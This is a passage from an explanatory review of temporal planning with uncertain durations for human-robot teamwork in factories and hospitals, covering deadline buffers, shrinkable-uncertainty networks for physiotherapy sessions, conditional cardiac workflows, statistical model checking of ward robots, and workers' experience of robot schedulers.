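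For strict deadlines, the thesis proposes calculating the time buffer by adding up the differences between the longest and shortest times of every task in a job, then taking the largest total among the jobs. Suppose a job has three tasks that take 5 to 12, 2 to 3 and 4 to 6 minutes. The shortest total is 11 minutes and the buffer is 7 + 1 + 2 = 10 minutes, so the deadline is minute 21, which is the sum of the three longest times.

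The formula leaves out time spent waiting for a machine. If two jobs each need the same machine for 5 to 12 minutes, the formula gives both a deadline of minute 12, but the second may finish as late as minute 24. A designer should therefore use the formula as a first guess and trust only the controllability check that follows.

Other tests treated deadlines as preferences. A modest reward for finishing early cut missed deadlines from nearly 100% to between 20% and 30%, and made schedules at most 5% longer. In one comparison, where task times varied by up to 60% either way, the method missed 36% of deadlines and a fixed schedule from earlier research missed about 80%. The thesis describes this as full worst-case feasibility, but that cannot apply to deadlines missed more than a third of the time. The check probably covered the order of tasks and the sharing of machines, while the optimiser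 treated deadlines only as preferences. Buyers should ask which requirements a certificate of controllability includes before relying on it.

No workers took part, and the simulated delays were easier to plan for than real ones. Every duration within a task's limits was equally likely, and one slow task did not change the chance that the next would be slow. The simulation left out breakdowns, shift changes and machine setup. The thesis acknowledges these gaps and reports that its largest problem already failed the check when task durations followed a distribution with a long tail of slow tasks.

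The two factory projects from 2026 concentrated on distance and stopping. Kim and colleagues' robot worked around real employees in a motor factory, and Ding and colleagues' humanoid underwent physical stopping tests at Siemens. Neither project proves that the robot will arrive within a set time window after a person finishes a task.

### Treatment times that staff can agree to shorten

Much of the hospital research concerns plans that staff carry out without a robot. Lanz, Posenato and colleagues give the example of a physiotherapy session in *Simple Temporal Networks with Partially Shrinkable Uncertainty*. The patient cycles for 5 to 20 minutes, rests for 1 to 5, and stretches for 10 to 40, and the session must last 25 to 50 minutes in total. One therapist decides how long the cycling lasts, another decides the stretching, and the planner controls only the length of the rest period.

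If both therapists may use their full ranges, no strategy works. Their longest choices total 61 minutes even with the shortest rest (20 + 1 + 40), and their shortest total only 20 minutes even with the longest rest (5 + 5 + 10). An ordinary STNU cannot express a requirement that the second therapist take account of what has already happened.

Lanz and colleagues therefore give the stretching two ranges. The outer range is still 10 to 40 minutes, and the planner may shrink it before the stretching starts. Inside it is a *core* of 15 to 20 minutes that must always remain available. The plan now works, as these cases show:

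| Cycling | Rest | Times left open for stretching |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 15 to 40 minutes |
| 12 minutes | 1 minute | 12 to 37 minutes |
| 20 minutes | 1 minute | 10 to 29 minutes |

The first row is the tightest. If the rest lasts 4 minutes, the stretching would have to last at least 16 minutes for the session to reach 25, and that would cut into the core.

Once the stretching begins, the therapist can choose any time in the remaining range. Lanz and colleagues show that no combination of ordinary requirements and contingent durations can express this, and that checking the new kind of network is as efficient as checking an STNU. An STNU is the special case in which the core fills the whole range.

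Clinicians should set the core from what patients need. If patients sometimes need 35 minutes of stretching but the core ends at 20, the therapist can be forced to stop too early after a long ride on the bicycle.

### Treatments that depend on a test

Many treatments also branch. Hunsberger and colleagues give a sample plan for a heart patient, who first receives 2 to 4 minutes of care before reaching the hospital and an evaluation of 5 to 20 minutes. The patient then has either a coronary intervention, in which doctors open a blocked artery with a catheter (25 to 45 minutes), or fibrinolytic therapy, a drug treatment that dissolves the clot (80 to 90 minutes). Some patients then need a further therapy of 10 to 20 minutes.

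Software checks such a plan by converting it into a conditional network that represents each task as a contingent duration and each branching point as an observation.

In the example, a patient who has both the drug treatment and the further therapy must finish the therapy 136 to 150 minutes after the drug treatment starts. The therapy may take as little as 10 minutes, so it must start at minute 126 or later. It may also take 20, so it must start by minute 130. The drug treatment ends by minute 90, so staff can always start the therapy within this window if the steps in between fit.

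Another interval in the plan must last 32 to 42 minutes after the drug treatment but 1 to 31 minutes after the coronary intervention. These ranges do not overlap, so no single duration works for every patient, and the strategy has to wait for the evaluation.

The 2012 paper defined the problem and gave reliable rules for deriving new limits, but not a complete test. Its times are for a sample workflow, and it reports no use with patients. Such a check would help a hospital find a rule that cannot be kept on some branch of a workflow, but it would not show that the durations are right for the hospital's patients.

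### Robots on the ward

Livia Lestingi and colleagues have applied formal verification to service robots that guide or assist people in hospitals. Their models include human fatigue and "free will", meaning that people may not behave as expected. Their method, *statistical model checking*, runs the model many times with random behaviour and estimates how likely the robot is to complete its mission.

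For example, suppose a patient's fatigue after walking for t minutes is 1 − e^(−0.1t), where 1 is exhaustion. A robot that must offer a rest before fatigue reaches 0.5 has 6.9 minutes to do so. The model can then assign probabilities to the patient sitting down early or continuing to walk. About 740 simulated runs are enough to estimate the chance of success to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. This estimate applies only to the modeled patient, so if real patients tire twice as fast, more runs will not reveal the error.

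Like a chance constraint, this approach differs from controllability by giving a probability, which suits patients whose behaviour has no firm limits. It can also account for fatigue that builds up from one task to the next, which an STNU with independent durations cannot.

Robots can also help coordinate a hospital ward. In *Robotic Assistance in Coordination of Patient Care* (2016), Gombolay, Shah and colleagues tested a robot's advice on obstetric nurses and doctors, and later demonstrated the robot on a working ward. Staff accepted its good recommendations 90% of the time. The experiment deliberately included poor advice because people might trust a robot too readily. Staff made the final decisions, and the system did not guarantee timing.

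Uncertain human timing is even less of an issue for most robots in operating theatres, since they move only as the surgeon directs and have no schedule of their own. Rehabilitation robots often adjust their help to each movement the patient makes, but this moment-to-moment control is little evidence of whether the session will end on time.

### Why hospitals are harder

A factory can time the same job hundreds of times, keep the layout fixed and train everyone who enters the cell. Strassmair and Taylor note that production records often already contain the locations of tools and parts, task descriptions and expected times. Hospitals keep records too, but their cases vary more, and some operations have no historical average to go by.

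Emergencies add delays that no range for a single task can cover. If a therapist is called away at random, once every four hours on average, about 19% of 50-minute sessions will have at least one call. A guarantee that excludes emergencies would lapse in those sessions, and widening the range to include emergencies would make most plans fail. It is more useful to check two plans, one for the normal session and one that starts when the therapist leaves and brings the patient to a safe resting position.

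Factories and hospitals also face different kinds of deadlines. If the sealant sets too soon, the factory can buy another sealant or scrap the frame. A hospital can't change how long heart muscle survives without blood, so if it fails the check, it has to add staff, move equipment closer or choose another treatment.

Patients have also had less say than workers in whether to share a plan with a robot, although many workers have little choice either. Patients may be in pain, confused or unable to press a button, so assumptions that seem mild in Chaski's trial, such as that people will announce every start and finish, become unreasonable. Staff or sensors should provide this information instead, and the plan should still be safe if the patient does nothing the robot expects.

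### Efficiency and the people doing the work

Most of the factory studies measure success by time saved, but saving time may also remove pauses that workers use to rest. Chaski cut about 38 seconds of idle time from a task of 11 to 15 minutes, or roughly 5%. Over an eight-hour shift of similar work, that would be more than 20 minutes. Standing and watching a robot is a nuisance in a short trial, but late in a shift it may be the only rest a worker gets, and scheduled breaks would have to replace it.

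The evidence is mixed on whether people or robots should decide who does what and when. Strassmair and Taylor cite a study in which people were most satisfied with efficient teamwork that left them some freedom over who did what. Liu and colleagues cite research in which teams worked faster, and felt they worked together more smoothly, when the robot had authority over the schedule. People had tended to give themselves too much of the work. They also liked robots that considered their preferences, but not necessarily at the team's expense. These findings are compatible if workers care more about having a say in which tasks they do than about scheduling them.

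Liu and colleagues' experiment with 90 people supports giving workers some variety in their tasks. Their scheduler learns how quickly each person improves and keeps the risk of missing deadlines within a limit. It can keep the assignments that look best so far or try new ones to find out what people are good at. People performed better, and felt that they and the robot made a better team, when the scheduler spent more time trying new assignments. In simulations, the method also produced schedules 45% shorter than the baseline for 20 tasks and 19% shorter for 50. A manager who looks only at the next hour's forecast would miss the benefit of variety, because people usually take longer at first on an unfamiliar task.

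Workers also need to understand a schedule that keeps changing. Gombolay and colleagues added a penalty to Tercio for moving work from one team member to another, accepting slightly longer schedules as a result. The Delft thesis proposes recording the reason for every decision the executive makes, so that an operator can inspect and overrule the decision. Overruling a decision may take the plan outside what the check covered, so the software should rerun the check and report the result without blocking the change.

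Lanz and colleagues' core range could protect workers as well as therapists. Suppose the sealant worker takes 1 to 4 minutes to inspect the bead after applying it, and she and her employer agree that she must always be allowed up to 2 minutes. If the job is running late, the executive could shorten the outer range before she starts inspecting, but it could never allow her less than 2 minutes, however far behind the next station is.
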